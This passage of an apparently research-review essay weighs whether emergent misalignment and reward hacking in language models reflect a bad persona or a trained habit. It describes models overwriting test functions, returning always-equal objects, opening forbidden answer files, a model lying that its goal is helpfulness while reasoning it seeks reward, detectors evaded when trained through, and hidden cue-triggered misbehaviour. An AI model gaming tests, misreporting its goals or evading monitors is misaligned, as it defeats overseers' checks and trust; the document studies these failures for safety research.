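so if the cosine between them is 0.2, a fifth of the change spills over. Bad data whose features happen to lie near toxic ones would then make a model toxic, without the network having concluded anything about who wrote the data. This is compatible with nearly all the steering results. A toxic persona feature could be both necessary and sufficient for the bad answers, and still have become active by spillover.

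Wyse and colleagues (2025) propose that an emergently misaligned model follows cues in the prompt too readily and perceives hostile intent in ordinary questions. The model would interpret a question about making money quickly as a request for a criminal plan, and comply. The misbehavior would then come partly from how the model interprets the user's request. Nadaf's subspace could also be representing what the model is being asked to do.

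Costa and Vicente think the toxic persona feature could reflect either a dark persona that training selected or a general failure to keep characters apart. They found that most models trained on insecure code rated nearly everything highly when answering the moral questionnaire as themselves. The original models, when told to play toxic characters, gave low ratings to care and fairness. If training on insecure code had simply selected a toxic character, the two profiles should have looked more alike. This isn't conclusive, because a toxic character who lies about its values would also rate care and fairness highly. The loss of effective dimensions in Qwen3-235B was also modest. It was about 10% in the final layer, but averaged over all layers, the difference from the secure-code control was only half a percentage point.

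Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) go further in *An Emergent Mirage* and doubt that there is a robust phenomenon to explain. In their experiments, training on a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once and keep them aligned. This depended largely on the length of the responses. When the researchers equalized the lengths, they could misalign and realign the models repeatedly. They also found only limited evidence of stable internal signatures. Nadaf replies that the mismatch in length was in answers that Rao and colleagues generated for their own realignment training, and that they compared successive versions of a model without a baseline or an intervention. The reply seems fair, but Rao and colleagues' result is still a reason not to infer much from how quickly misalignment goes away.

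### Playing a part and changing beliefs

If emergent misalignment were just the model playing a villain, it should resemble other role-play internally. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this with probes for truth in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They trained the probes on 800 true and 800 false statements, and scaled the output so that a typical false statement scores 0 and a typical true one scores 1. They then had models play historical figures such as Darwin, and applied the probes to false statements those people would have believed, for instance that light travels through an ether.

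Role-play changed what the models said much more than how they represented the statements internally. Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuned on 300 answers in character, took on the right identity 98% of the time, but its internal scores for the false beliefs rose by only 0.05. In an emergently misaligned version of the same model, the scores for false statements denying or endorsing historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The misaligned model also stood by false statements 56% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% for the role-playing model. But it gave misaligned answers to ordinary open-ended questions only 6% of the time, so its internal change was much larger than its everyday behavior would suggest.

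The comparison is imperfect because the two models learned from different data and the probes scored different statements. A truth probe might also respond to how likely a statement is to appear in text. But the rise was much larger for statements about atrocities than for neutral ones, so general confusion is an unlikely explanation.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tried a deeper kind of character training, in which the model learns from a short constitution for the character and from descriptions of itself that it writes in character. This raised the scores by 0.12, and the model stood by the character's false beliefs 62% of the time. So a persona can affect what a model internally treats as true if the training is deep enough.

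An Assistant that pretends to be Darwin is still the Assistant, and presumably still knows that there is no ether. Under the persona selection model, bad training changes the Assistant itself, so emergent misalignment need not resemble role-play. The difference between the two counts against the model only acting, but it leaves open whether the Assistant has acquired a worse character or training has damaged its grasp of certain facts.

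### What a trait direction can establish

Work on refusal shows that a direction can causally affect a model's behavior without implying much about its character. Researchers found that removing a single direction stops a model from refusing requests, and adding it makes the model refuse. The direction could carry a decision to refuse regardless of how the network reached it, so even a model with a crude habit of refusing anything that mentions weapons might use such a direction.

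A network might produce bad advice in several steps. It might represent the speaker as reckless, then represent the coming answer as harmful, and then produce the harmful words. Blocking any of these steps stops the bad advice, but only the representation of the speaker has much to do with character. Persona vectors and Drake and Eberstadt's direction could correspond to any of the steps. Nadaf's subspace is a better candidate for representing the speaker, because the words were the same in both readings.

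Making a model misbehave by adding a direction also shows only that the network *can* misbehave in that way. Vetter and colleagues found that the features best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 didn't reliably remove it when subtracted from fine-tuned models, so those models were apparently misbehaving by some other means. A feature that causes misalignment when added and removes it when subtracted, like the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, is much better evidence about what fine-tuning changed.

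Even a perfect result would not fully settle the dispute, because a model with a router could also produce it. If the router selected a dishonest programmer only when tests were failing, removing the representation of that programmer would stop the rigging. The character explanation predicts the same outcome, even though reward had built a habit of switching.

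## What has been found inside models that learned to cheat for reward?

The steering experiments on GPT-4o's "toxic persona" feature and on Nadaf's subspace used models that had learned to misbehave by imitating bad examples. A model that learns to cheat from reward, as in the working-days case, has no examples to imitate, so the habit explanation should fit such a model best. Researchers have recently begun to record the activations of models as they learn to cheat from reward.

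### A direction for shortcuts

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B, programming problems from LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 points if it compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, although nothing in the prompt suggested it.

Phi-4-mini and Llama both tried to rewrite the tests from the first steps of training, but their own programs failed the new checks they wrote. Between about steps 10 and 25, they mostly attempted the problems honestly, with little success. They then went back to rewriting the tests, this time with a line that printed a message and checked nothing, and cheating became their main approach. When Wu and Tang used easier problems, Phi-4-mini got enough reward from honest solutions that it did not return to rewriting tests, but Llama still did.

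The later part of this fits the habit explanation, since the models ended up doing whatever was rewarded. The early part is harder for that explanation to account for. Wu and Tang chose models released before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became a standard part of post-training, so reward for passing tests is very unlikely to have taught them to tamper with tests. They already had some tendency to do it, and reward developed that into a method that worked.

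Wu and Tang built directions for three concepts: taking shortcuts, deceiving an evaluator and being aware of an evaluation. For each concept, they put together 80 pairs of sentences that had nothing to do with code. In one shortcut pair, the speaker notices that a metric counts closed support tickets, then decides to close tickets without fixing anything in one version and to fix the underlying problem in the other. They computed each direction from 60 pairs, in much the same way as a persona vector, and checked it on the other 20. Each direction ranked all 20 correctly.

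They then measured how far the activations in each programming attempt lay along each direction. The shortcut score rose with the rate of cheating and stayed flat in models trained without access to the tests. A randomly chosen cheating attempt had a higher shortcut score than a randomly chosen non-cheating one 97% of the time. For the control directions (verbosity, formality and code style), the figure was 51% to 57%, where guessing gives 50%. The deception score rose only slightly, and the evaluation awareness score rose moderately in Phi-4-mini and hardly at all in Llama.

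Reinforcement learning barely changed the directions. When Wu and Tang rebuilt them from the trained models, the new directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the originals. So the network already had a representation that covered both neglected support tickets and rigged test functions before it was rewarded for writing code. We would expect this kind of reuse if the persona selection model is right.

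It isn't yet evidence of a character, because the sentences describe what someone does as well as what they are like. Closing a ticket without fixing anything is a shortcut no matter who does it. A person who bites their nails out of habit can still recognize nail-biting, and a network with only a habit of overwriting tests could likewise represent the result as a shortcut.

Wu and Tang take the weak deception signal to suggest that the models represent hacking mainly as opportunism. That would fit either a habit or the test-gamer, a persona that rigs tests but is honest elsewhere. But the speakers in their deception sentences are rather sinister, hiding a secret agenda or pretending to cooperate, so someone who exaggerates in a progress report might not score high on that direction either.

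Their interventions don't establish that the shortcut representation causes the cheating. Removing it from the activations while the model generated its training attempts lowered the final rate of cheating only from 99.9% to 72.3% in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 53.4% in Llama. (They suspect that the network learned to bypass the blocked direction.) Cutting the reward of attempts with high shortcut scores lowered the rates much further, to 24.9% and 15.1%. But a penalty from an outside language model that read only the text also lowered them, to 31.6% and 23.6%. Penalizing the attempts flagged by any reliable detector of cheating will probably reduce cheating, whatever drives it.

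### Learning what the tests check

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied what a model learns before it starts cheating regularly. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on competition problems, with reward from a test program that had three loopholes. A solution could exploit the simplest one by returning an object whose equality check always returns true, so that every comparison succeeds. A second, complete test program recorded whether the solutions really worked, but didn't affect the reward.

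At intervals during training, researchers showed the model the same set of solutions and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and, if the tests would accept a wrong solution, why. Two other language models scored the answers. Scores on the three questions crossed a fixed threshold at about steps 27, 47 and 103, respectively. The model didn't cheat on a quarter of its attempts until about step 164.

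The answers also helped predict how much the model would cheat later. Versions of the model that cheated less than 5% of the time but scored high on all three questions were cheating 37% of the time twenty steps later. Versions that already cheated 15% to 30% of the time but scored low reached only 25%.

The simplest version of the habit explanation doesn't require the model to understand the tests, so these results suggest that this version is incomplete. But they don't point to a bad character. A careful engineer also knows what a test suite fails to check, and uses that knowledge to write better tests. Beigi and colleagues likewise describe the ability as one that can serve either honest work or cheating.

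One of their examples suggests that a model can start cheating before it understands that it is cheating. At step 40 the model already returns the object that equals everything, and its written reasoning presents this as a way of matching the target. At step 80 its reasoning expresses doubt about whether this counts. By step 140 the model writes that it hasn't solved the problem but that the tests will accept the answer, and it submits. The share of the fixed set of cheating solutions that its reasoning defended as correct also fell, from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200.

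A model with a corner-cutter persona should know that it is cutting a corner. At step 40 the model seems instead to have stumbled on a trick that works, which is closer to a habit. This is weak evidence, though, because about a third of the understanding of loopholes that the model showed when asked directly was missing from its written reasoning.

At about step 180, when the model was cheating in 40% of its attempts, Beigi and colleagues copied it and continued training the copies with different rewards, without telling them about the change. When the researchers closed two of the three loopholes, the model switched to the third. Its ability to explain that loophole improved 12 to 17 steps before it started using the loophole more. When they switched to the complete tests, cheating fell to 6% within 20 steps, but the model's understanding of the loopholes hardly declined. After 80 steps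 they brought back the flawed tests, and cheating passed 25% again within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

This resembles outcome devaluation, the psychologists' test for habits, but that test withholds further reward so that only what the subject already knows can change its behavior. Here training continued, so a habit would also have weakened when it was no longer rewarded and recovered when it was rewarded again. Psychologists have also long found that animals relearn an extinguished response faster than they first learned it. The lead of 12 to 17 steps is better evidence that the model was using what it knew about the loopholes.

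Beigi and colleagues also built a direction for each of the three abilities from the model's activations at step 200, and measured it at every earlier stage. All three became detectable slightly before the model's answers improved. Because the directions came from a model that had already learned to cheat, this method would miss anything the model relied on early but had dropped by step 200.

Removing all three directions cut the rate of cheating by 26 percentage points, more than removing random directions did, and barely changed ordinary coding accuracy, which fell from 61% to 59%. But it also made the model fail the flawed tests more often, so Beigi and colleagues conclude only that the directions play a part in behavior that depends on the evaluator. None of the three represents a trait such as dishonesty, so the experiment doesn't show how much removing a trait direction would reduce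 cheating.

### Training through a detector

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire trained Qwen3.5-9B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The instructions told the model not to open a file containing the target. The prompt also gave a range whose lowest number was always the target, so a model could earn full reward by noticing this pattern instead of opening the file. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of attempts in which the model opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates.

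The researchers then gave the trained model chess puzzles, with the solution in another forbidden file. The model opened that file in 30% of puzzles before the Countdown training and in 99% afterwards, without any training on chess. A habit of opening answer files would carry over like this because both tasks have such a file, though a habit tied to number puzzles would not. The result is therefore compatible with both the persona and habit explanations.

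Fel and colleagues also tried to prevent the cheating by subtracting an internal score from the reward. They computed the score using a direction that separates cheating from honest work. They built one direction from activations when the model calls a tool, and another from examples of honest and cheating solutions to ordinary software tasks. Every version of the penalty brought file-opening close to zero, including in chess, while penalizing a random direction had no effect. A version that took its score from a separate, frozen model worked just as well. Like Wu and Tang's penalty, this method only has to detect the cheating, so its success doesn't show what causes it.

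What happened to the detector matters more here. Let s be the score and λ the size of the penalty, so that the reward becomes

r − λs.

If training treats s as a fixed number for each attempt, it can reward the model only for writing something different. If training also passes gradients through s, it adjusts the weights in whatever way directly lowers s. The score can then fall because the activations it measures have changed, even if the text stays the same.

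The original detector's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when gradients passed through the score, but stayed between 87% and 90% when they did not. Guessing would give 50%. When Fel and colleagues fitted a new detector to each trained model, its accuracy was 97% to 98%. The network still encoded the difference between forbidden and permitted tool calls, but along a different direction.

Anyone using only the original detector would have concluded that the distinction had almost disappeared. If the detector had been for dishonest programmers instead of forbidden tool calls, the same mistake would have looked like evidence for the habit explanation. Fitting a new detector doesn't always help. In some of Fel and colleagues' image experiments, information survived in a nonlinear form that a linear detector can't find. But the fall to 57% is probably an extreme case, because ordinary reward training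 doesn't optimize against a detector, and Wu and Tang's directions hardly moved.

### What reward changes and what it reuses

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same base model on the same math data, one to imitate worked solutions and the other with rewards for correct answers. They used a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder trained on several models at once, to compare the strength of each feature across the models. Imitation produced many features that were nearly absent from the base model, while reward produced few of these and mostly changed the strength of features that the models shared.

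The weights seem to follow a similar pattern. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning meaningfully changes only a small fraction of a model's weights, and that this was true for all seven algorithms tested.

Training with reward therefore seems to reuse even more of the pretrained network than imitation does, although the habit explanation should be strongest for reward. This could support the persona selection model, depending on what reward training reuses. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on math. Most of the change was in about ten features, and those that grew stronger were for arithmetic symbols, breaks between steps and math formatting.

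Adding the strengthened features to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5% to 19%, close to the 17.5% achieved by reinforcement learning. The share that were correct regardless of format changed much less, so much of the apparent improvement came from putting answers where the grader would find them.

The formatting is a very clear example of a rewarded habit. Marks and colleagues could call it a new fact about the Assistant, as they do with tool syntax, but it is hardly a character trait. Yet its trace inside the model consists of existing features that have become stronger, so a habit of cheating might look the same.

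Du and colleagues trained their model only briefly, and after 2,000 more steps it also got better at the math itself. But even where reinforcement learning seemed to have taught a model something new, the model could often do it already. Du and colleagues found 29 problems that a related model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 tries at each problem before training, the model solved all 29. Wu and Tang's models had likewise tried to rewrite the tests before reward could have taught them to.

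It is still unclear how much post-training can teach a model from scratch. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to gain a new ability after being fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles.

Some features appear only after post-training. Marks and colleagues report that these made up less than 1% of the total in a study by Minder and colleagues. The new features often concern refusal, false information, questions about the model's emotions, or the markers that divide a conversation into turns. Marks and colleagues accept that post-training taught these models something new, but they leave open whether the new features extend the Assistant persona or were learned from scratch, and whether that distinction is important.

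Even less than 1% of features could still matter, because this figure doesn't measure how much each feature does. In an autoencoder the size of the one that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-4o, 1% would be about 21,000 features, and they singled out just ten as the strongest controls on misalignment.

The true share may also be higher, because Marks and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", a bias toward finding reused representations because they are easier to recognize. This could happen because researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts that activate it, and many features from pretraining respond to things that people write about. A feature for a quirk of one test program might respond to bits of code with nothing obvious in common, and researchers wouldn't know what to call it.

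The other methods have a similar bias. Researchers can build a direction from contrasting sentences only for a concept they have already thought of, as Wu and Tang did for shortcuts. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining data, so it is poorly suited to finding anything that arose later.

Steering can also miss features that matter. Du and colleagues found a set of features for arithmetic reasoning whose removal clearly lowered accuracy, but adding them to the original model recovered only a small part of the gain from reinforcement learning. They suggest that reasoning depends on a computation the network has to sustain, which a fixed direction can't supply. If cheating depended on a similar computation, adding the right features might not produce it.

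### What would a habit look like inside a network?

Proponents of the persona explanation can name what they are looking for, such as a direction for malice that exists before the bad training and drives the misbehavior afterwards. No published study appears to specify an equivalent for habit. None of the three studies of reward-trained cheaters checked its models against a persona vector or the toxic persona feature, though Wu and Tang's deception direction comes close. Even the claim that these models lack a persona signal is therefore still a guess.

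A few measurements might look like signatures of habit but could also reflect a change in persona. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) compares the main direction of the weight changes at step 20 of training with the main direction at step 80. The similarity was about 0.8 in a run without reward hacking and roughly 0.2 lower in a run with it. The lower similarity may be a useful warning sign of hacking, but the weight changes might well have turned in the same way if training had shifted the Assistant toward a worse character at step 50.

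*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) derives a steering direction by contrasting passages in which a model hacks with passages in which it declines to, and applies it at the layer that best separates the two. The direction may represent a decision to cheat, but either a persona or a habit could produce that decision.

Activity that depends on a particular cue isn't a reliable sign of habit either. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to be evil only when the prompt contains a trigger. Its activations moved sharply along an "evil" persona direction when the trigger was present, but not on failed requests without it. The behavior therefore seems to have involved a persona, even though it was as narrow as a habit.

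A toy calculation suggests what a more specific signature might be. It comes from none of these studies. Suppose the network already has a direction c for "the prompt contains failing tests" and a direction a for "return the expected output for these inputs". Reward could then change the weights of one layer by

ΔW = η a cᵀ,

where η is the size of the change. If the layer's input is h, its output changes by η (c · h) a. When the prompt contains failing tests, c · h is large and the network gets a push toward cheating. When it doesn't, c · h is near zero and almost nothing happens.

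The network has a new habit but no new feature, because features c and a both existed before. Training on reward built the connection between them. A crosscoder would show only that an old feature had become more active, because it lists features, not the connections between them.

Other explanations would connect different things. Let t be a direction for a trait such as dishonesty, and let g be a direction that is active whenever the Assistant is speaking.

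| Weight change | What sets it off | What it adds | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| η a cᵀ | Failing tests | The cheat | Habit |
| η t gᵀ | Any turn by the Assistant | Dishonesty | Character |
| η t cᵀ | Failing tests | Dishonesty | Router |

Finding such a connection in a trained model would be much harder than writing it down, because real training changes many layers at once and the effects aren't simply linear. But finding one would be positive evidence for a habit. At the moment, almost the only way to show that a cheat is a habit is to look for a persona and fail to find one.

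How much that failure should count depends on how good the search is. Suppose researchers have a 60% chance of finding a direction for dishonesty that is active during the cheating if a dishonest character is responsible, and a 20% chance if a habit is responsible, because the network may represent the act as dishonest without that representation causing it. Finding the direction then favors the character explanation by three to one, but not finding it favors the habit explanation by only two to one (80% against 40%). If the 60% chance were 95% instead, not finding the direction would favor habit by sixteen to one (80% against 5%).

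Nobody has measured that rate for cheating learned from reward. The streetlight effect might make it fairly high, because tools that are good at finding representations from pretraining should find one of a dishonest programmer if it exists. The same effect would make a failure to find new machinery much less informative. Fel and colleagues' detector also shows how poorly a direction found before the network changed can work afterward.

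Even convincing evidence that a model has no representation of a dishonest programmer wouldn't show that it cheats out of habit, since a model that had come to pursue reward for its own sake might also cheat without one. Beigi and colleagues' model got better at explaining a loophole before it started using it more, which makes it at least somewhat like such a reward-seeker.

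## Does the way misbehavior spreads tell character from habit?

Researchers can also observe where a model misbehaves after it has learned to cheat, without using its activations. The best-known study of this kind is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). MacDiarmid and colleagues let models learn to cheat on coding tasks in a realistic reinforcement learning setup. The models reasoned in writing throughout. The tests afterwards included chat-style questions, agentic tasks (where a model takes many steps using tools) and realistic sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

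The sabotage Evans mentioned comes from this study, and he described another result in the interview with Qureshi. When a user asked a model about its goals, the model reasoned that its real goal was to maximize reward, but that people wouldn't be happy with that, so it should give an answer they would like. It then told the user that its goal was to be a helpful, harmless assistant.

A habit of passing coding tests wouldn't lead us to expect this lie, because no coding test had rewarded lying. The character explanation does lead us to expect lies, but the character here resembles the corner-cutting programmer less than it does the reward-seeker in the behavioral selection model, which would lie whenever it suspected that someone was grading its answer. Stories about AI contain many such systems, so a proponent of the character explanation could say that the reward-seeker is a character too.

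Anthropic's attempts to repair the models are more informative. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that further safety training on chat-like prompts brought misalignment to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on agentic tests. If the original training had produced one bad character that the network used everywhere, the repair should have worked more evenly. The result fits better with separate tendencies for separate kinds of situation. The persona selection model can accommodate this result, but it didn't predict where the repair would fail.

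### Permission to cheat

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using the technique to train Claude. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced both the misalignment and its reduction when hacking was permitted, using a simple open-source environment and four or five training runs per condition.

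The character explanation predicts that misbehavior will spread less if the model was permitted to cheat in training, because a permitted cheat is only weak evidence of a bad character. The simplest habit explanation predicts no difference, because the model was rewarded for the same acts either way.

Supervised fine-tuning allows a more controlled comparison, since researchers can keep the responses identical and change only the prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small base model on solutions that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. In some runs they added an instruction to the prompts, such as a request for code that passes the visible test but gives wrong results for any other input. They then tested the models on new problems without the instruction. Models trained with the instruction hacked less and solved more problems than those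 trained without it. With two of the four instructions tried, the model did better than it had before training, even though every training example was a hack.

Wichers and colleagues measured the trained behavior itself, while Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, measured how far misbehavior spread beyond it. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on reward hacking and on answers expressing odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. All three produced broad misalignment, and adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced it. When tested without that prompt, the models still showed the narrow behavior they had been trained on.

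The recorder solo result is strange, because liking recorder solos isn't malicious. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model infers bad intent from the data anyway, and that the prompt explains that intent away. The model could also have inferred someone contrary who enjoys annoying people, but nobody seems to have predicted the result from either the persona or the habit explanation.

Tan and colleagues' more general proposal is that an inoculation prompt makes the bad behavior less surprising, so training has less to change. A simple case shows how this works. Suppose a fraction q of the training examples hack, the model currently hacks with probability p when given the same prompt, and a single adjustable number sets the odds. One training step then moves that number in proportion to

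q − p.

When every training example hacks, the push is 0.95 if the model's own hacking rate, p, is 5%, but only 0.10 if an instruction to hack has raised p to 90%. If the instruction is kept but only half the examples hack, the push is −0.40, and training makes the model hack less. A researcher on the Wichers project gave much the same explanation in the comments on the forum post *Inoculation prompting*, saying that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen a "reward hacking persona".

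The same arithmetic works without a persona, because a smaller training update would also build a weaker habit. In reinforcement learning, if an instruction makes all eight attempts at the working-days function cheat successfully, each attempt earns the average reward and the update is zero. So the success of inoculation, by itself, favors the character explanation less than it seems to.

Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that elicited more of the bad behavior before training generally gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four comparisons. But in the hard-coding experiment with the base model, the prompts helped even though none of them elicited any hacking before training. They may have made hacks more likely without producing any in the samples, or the protection may depend on something besides surprise.

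### Does the instruction become a trigger?

The 75% to 90% reduction that MacDiarmid and colleagues found is compatible with the habit explanation. The training instruction may have become part of the habit's trigger, and they tested their models without it.

*Alex Mallen's Shortform* gives a reason to expect such a trigger in reinforcement learning. If a well-behaved model tries a hack only because the prompt permits hacking, reward will probably strengthen the connection between that prompt and the hack. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a clear case, in which two models trained with the added sentence "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly" hacked nearly 100% of the time when it was present and almost never when it was removed. The sentence is at most a hint, and it would hardly make rigging the tests look innocent to someone judging the Assistant's character, so the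 trigger seems the better explanation here.

If inoculation were only a trigger, though, any fixed sentence should work. Tan and colleagues tried a random string and a placebo prompt about writing code, which closely resembled a prompt that worked. Neither prevented misalignment from training on insecure code. In another experiment, they taught a small model to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". Prompts that relied on one of these associations protected the model only after it had learned the association. The words were the same in both cases, so their meaning to the model must have mattered.

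Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, got more mixed results from seven setups. Irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus, sometimes reduced unwanted behavior considerably. Riché and Warncke also reworded each inoculation prompt thousands of times, so that no fixed string could act as a trigger. For insecure code, the rewording removed the protection against broad misalignment. An inference about character should survive rewording, because it should depend on what the instruction means.

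The inoculation effect did survive in one setup, which trained a model to answer in French and in capitals using prompts that asked for capitals. When the prompt was always the same, the model showed neither trait in ordinary use. When the wording varied, it showed French but not capitals, which is the result inoculation is meant to produce. Riché and Warncke conclude that when inoculation works well, its effect is mostly genuine, but that triggers account for part of what is measured. They used fairly weak models and one training run per condition, so the size of the triggers' share is uncertain.

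*Shallow Beliefs* tests a different intervention, changing a model's beliefs about cheating, which persist when the prompt changes. If permission works by changing what a cheat implies, this should work too. The researchers trained the model on synthetic documents meant to override an association it already had. Its behavior suggested that it had acquired the new belief, but reward hacking still made it more misaligned. An inoculation prompt still protected this model.

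The trigger account predicts that failure, since a belief gives the model no cue to attach the cheating to. The paper's title suggests instead that the belief was too shallow to affect training. Similar documents did change what the model learned from reward when they taught a new association instead of overriding an old one. That makes it harder to blame the failure on the method, but the belief may still have been too weak in this case.

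*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut misalignment in three small models from about 7% to 0.3% or less, and that some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during testing. This counts directly against the idea that the prompt is only a trigger for stored misbehavior, because then restoring the prompt should have brought all of the misbehavior back.

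### Seafood and other cues

Dubiński and colleagues, including Evans, looked for misbehavior that ordinary tests miss. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were harmless. When 20% of the dishes were fish, the model gave no misaligned answers to the usual open-ended questions. When they changed "How do I make a quick buck?" to ask about the maritime industry, 4.3% of the answers were misaligned. In the interview, Evans gave the example of stealing cargo from ships.

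| Training data | Cue in the test | Ordinary questions | Questions with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisonous fish dishes (GPT-4o) | The sea or fishing | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% |
| Good chat with 20% insecure code (GPT-4o) | A request for a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chats (GPT-4o) | A request for a Python string | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | A teaching context | Near 0% | 7.1% |

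(The figures are rates of misaligned answers. Those for fish are for three questions that Dubiński and colleagues selected.)

Neither explanation would have easily predicted these results, in which a narrow cue leads to a wide range of bad acts. Someone who poisons fish dishes on purpose is presumably dangerous in other situations too, so a straightforward inference about the Assistant's character predicts misaligned answers to ordinary questions. However, the training set contained four harmless recipes for every poisonous one, which might have kept the bad character's weight low in general. A habit of adding poison to fish recipes, meanwhile, doesn't explain advice about stealing cargo.

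The teaching result fits poorly with the character explanation. Models trained on insecure code that users had requested for a class were the standard example of an innocent context preventing emergent misalignment. But GPT-4.1 seems to have learned some misalignment from that data and associated it with the classroom. GPT-4o hardly did, with a misalignment rate of 0.3% given the same classroom cue.

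Inoculation also leaves cues that can bring the behavior back. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 harmless facts that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. Every question about him carried the same formatting instruction. When asked for their names using that format, the models claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training lowered the rate to 1% or less in most runs, but the rate was nearly 100% when the test prompt included that sentence.

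In some runs, the model answered as Hitler again even when the instruction was "Never adopt any unexpected characters". An instruction to adopt an unexpected character might reasonably have this effect, but a network working out who the Assistant is from the meaning of its instructions would have no reason to respond this way to a prohibition. This is the result we would expect if the network were responding to familiar wording. Yet the response itself is a whole historical figure with his opinions, which is a very clear case of a persona.

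A cue's effect can also spread to words with similar meanings. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught models an invented word for use in inoculation prompts, then tested them with near-synonyms the models had supplied. On questions similar to the training data, misalignment rose from 0.21 to 0.51 when the prompt mentioned quarantine, to 0.43 for simulation and to 0.38 for a sandbox. So the trigger in the habit explanation can't always be a particular string. It may be a concept, which again makes it hard to say in advance which situations count as similar.

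Most of this evidence comes from training models to imitate responses written by other models, while reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues approximated reinforcement learning by training GPT-4.1 on its own deliberately wrong answers to trivia, under a prompt asking for wrong answers to trivia and truthful help with everything else. With that prompt present, 11.6% of its answers to other questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Merely similar prompts no longer had any effect.

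The 11.6% is surprising if the character explanation is right, because the prompt described a harmless character and the answers were the model's own. Some of the answers behind that figure might come from the model continuing the trivia game when asked open-ended questions, but the training must have added something to the prompt's original effect. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data cut the rate under the original prompt to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier version without reasoning. This may help explain why permission worked so well for Anthropic, whose models always reasoned first.

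### Models that describe themselves as good

Weckauff and colleagues showed each of their six misaligned models descriptions of a clearly aligned AI and a clearly misaligned one, and asked which it resembled more. The models trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme sports chose the misaligned one 96% to 100% of the time. The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice never chose it, yet they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions, respectively.

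The two groups also differed when each model had to pick its own answer from a pair. The financial model recognized 99% of its harmful answers. The insecure-code model recognized 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its harmful ones.

The mismatch means that the six models can't all have the same self-aware bad character. But a habit of giving bad financial advice shouldn't change how a model describes itself, unless the habit includes giving the worst available answer to any question. So the first group's behavior looks like character and the second group's looks more like habit, although the second group also gave harmful answers on subjects well beyond code, security and law.

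The second group's scores on a broader set of self-assessment questions count against the idea that these models acquired a deceptive character. On a scale where 1 means fully misaligned, they scored 0.28 to 0.41, while the original model scored 0.04. A consistently deceptive model would have hidden its misalignment and scored about the same as the original.

Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some training data strengthens the traits behind harmful behavior without strengthening those behind self-description. The directions for harmful behavior and self-description were nearly at right angles in every model, including those whose self-descriptions matched their behavior, so the angle can't explain why other models' self-descriptions didn't match. The suggestion may still be right, but if a persona's traits can change separately, we can infer less about a model's other traits from finding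 one bad one.

All three datasets in the matching group came from one earlier study, and none of the others did. So the split could reflect how that study's examples were written more than anything about medicine or law.

### Cheating twice

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports a finding that might seem to fit the habit explanation. The researchers had models play ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, in one conversation, with the answer in a hidden file. Once a model had read the file in one game, it was almost certain to do so again. Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive". The finding comes from three models with 20 conversations each, and two other models never cheated in this setup.

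A language model's weights don't change during a conversation, so the model can't learn a habit within one. At most, an earlier cheat could cue a habit that training had already built. Under the persona selection model, the earlier cheat is evidence about who is speaking. In the working-days model before reward training, with 2% corner-cutters, one rigged function would raise the chance of rigging another from 1.5% to about 34%.

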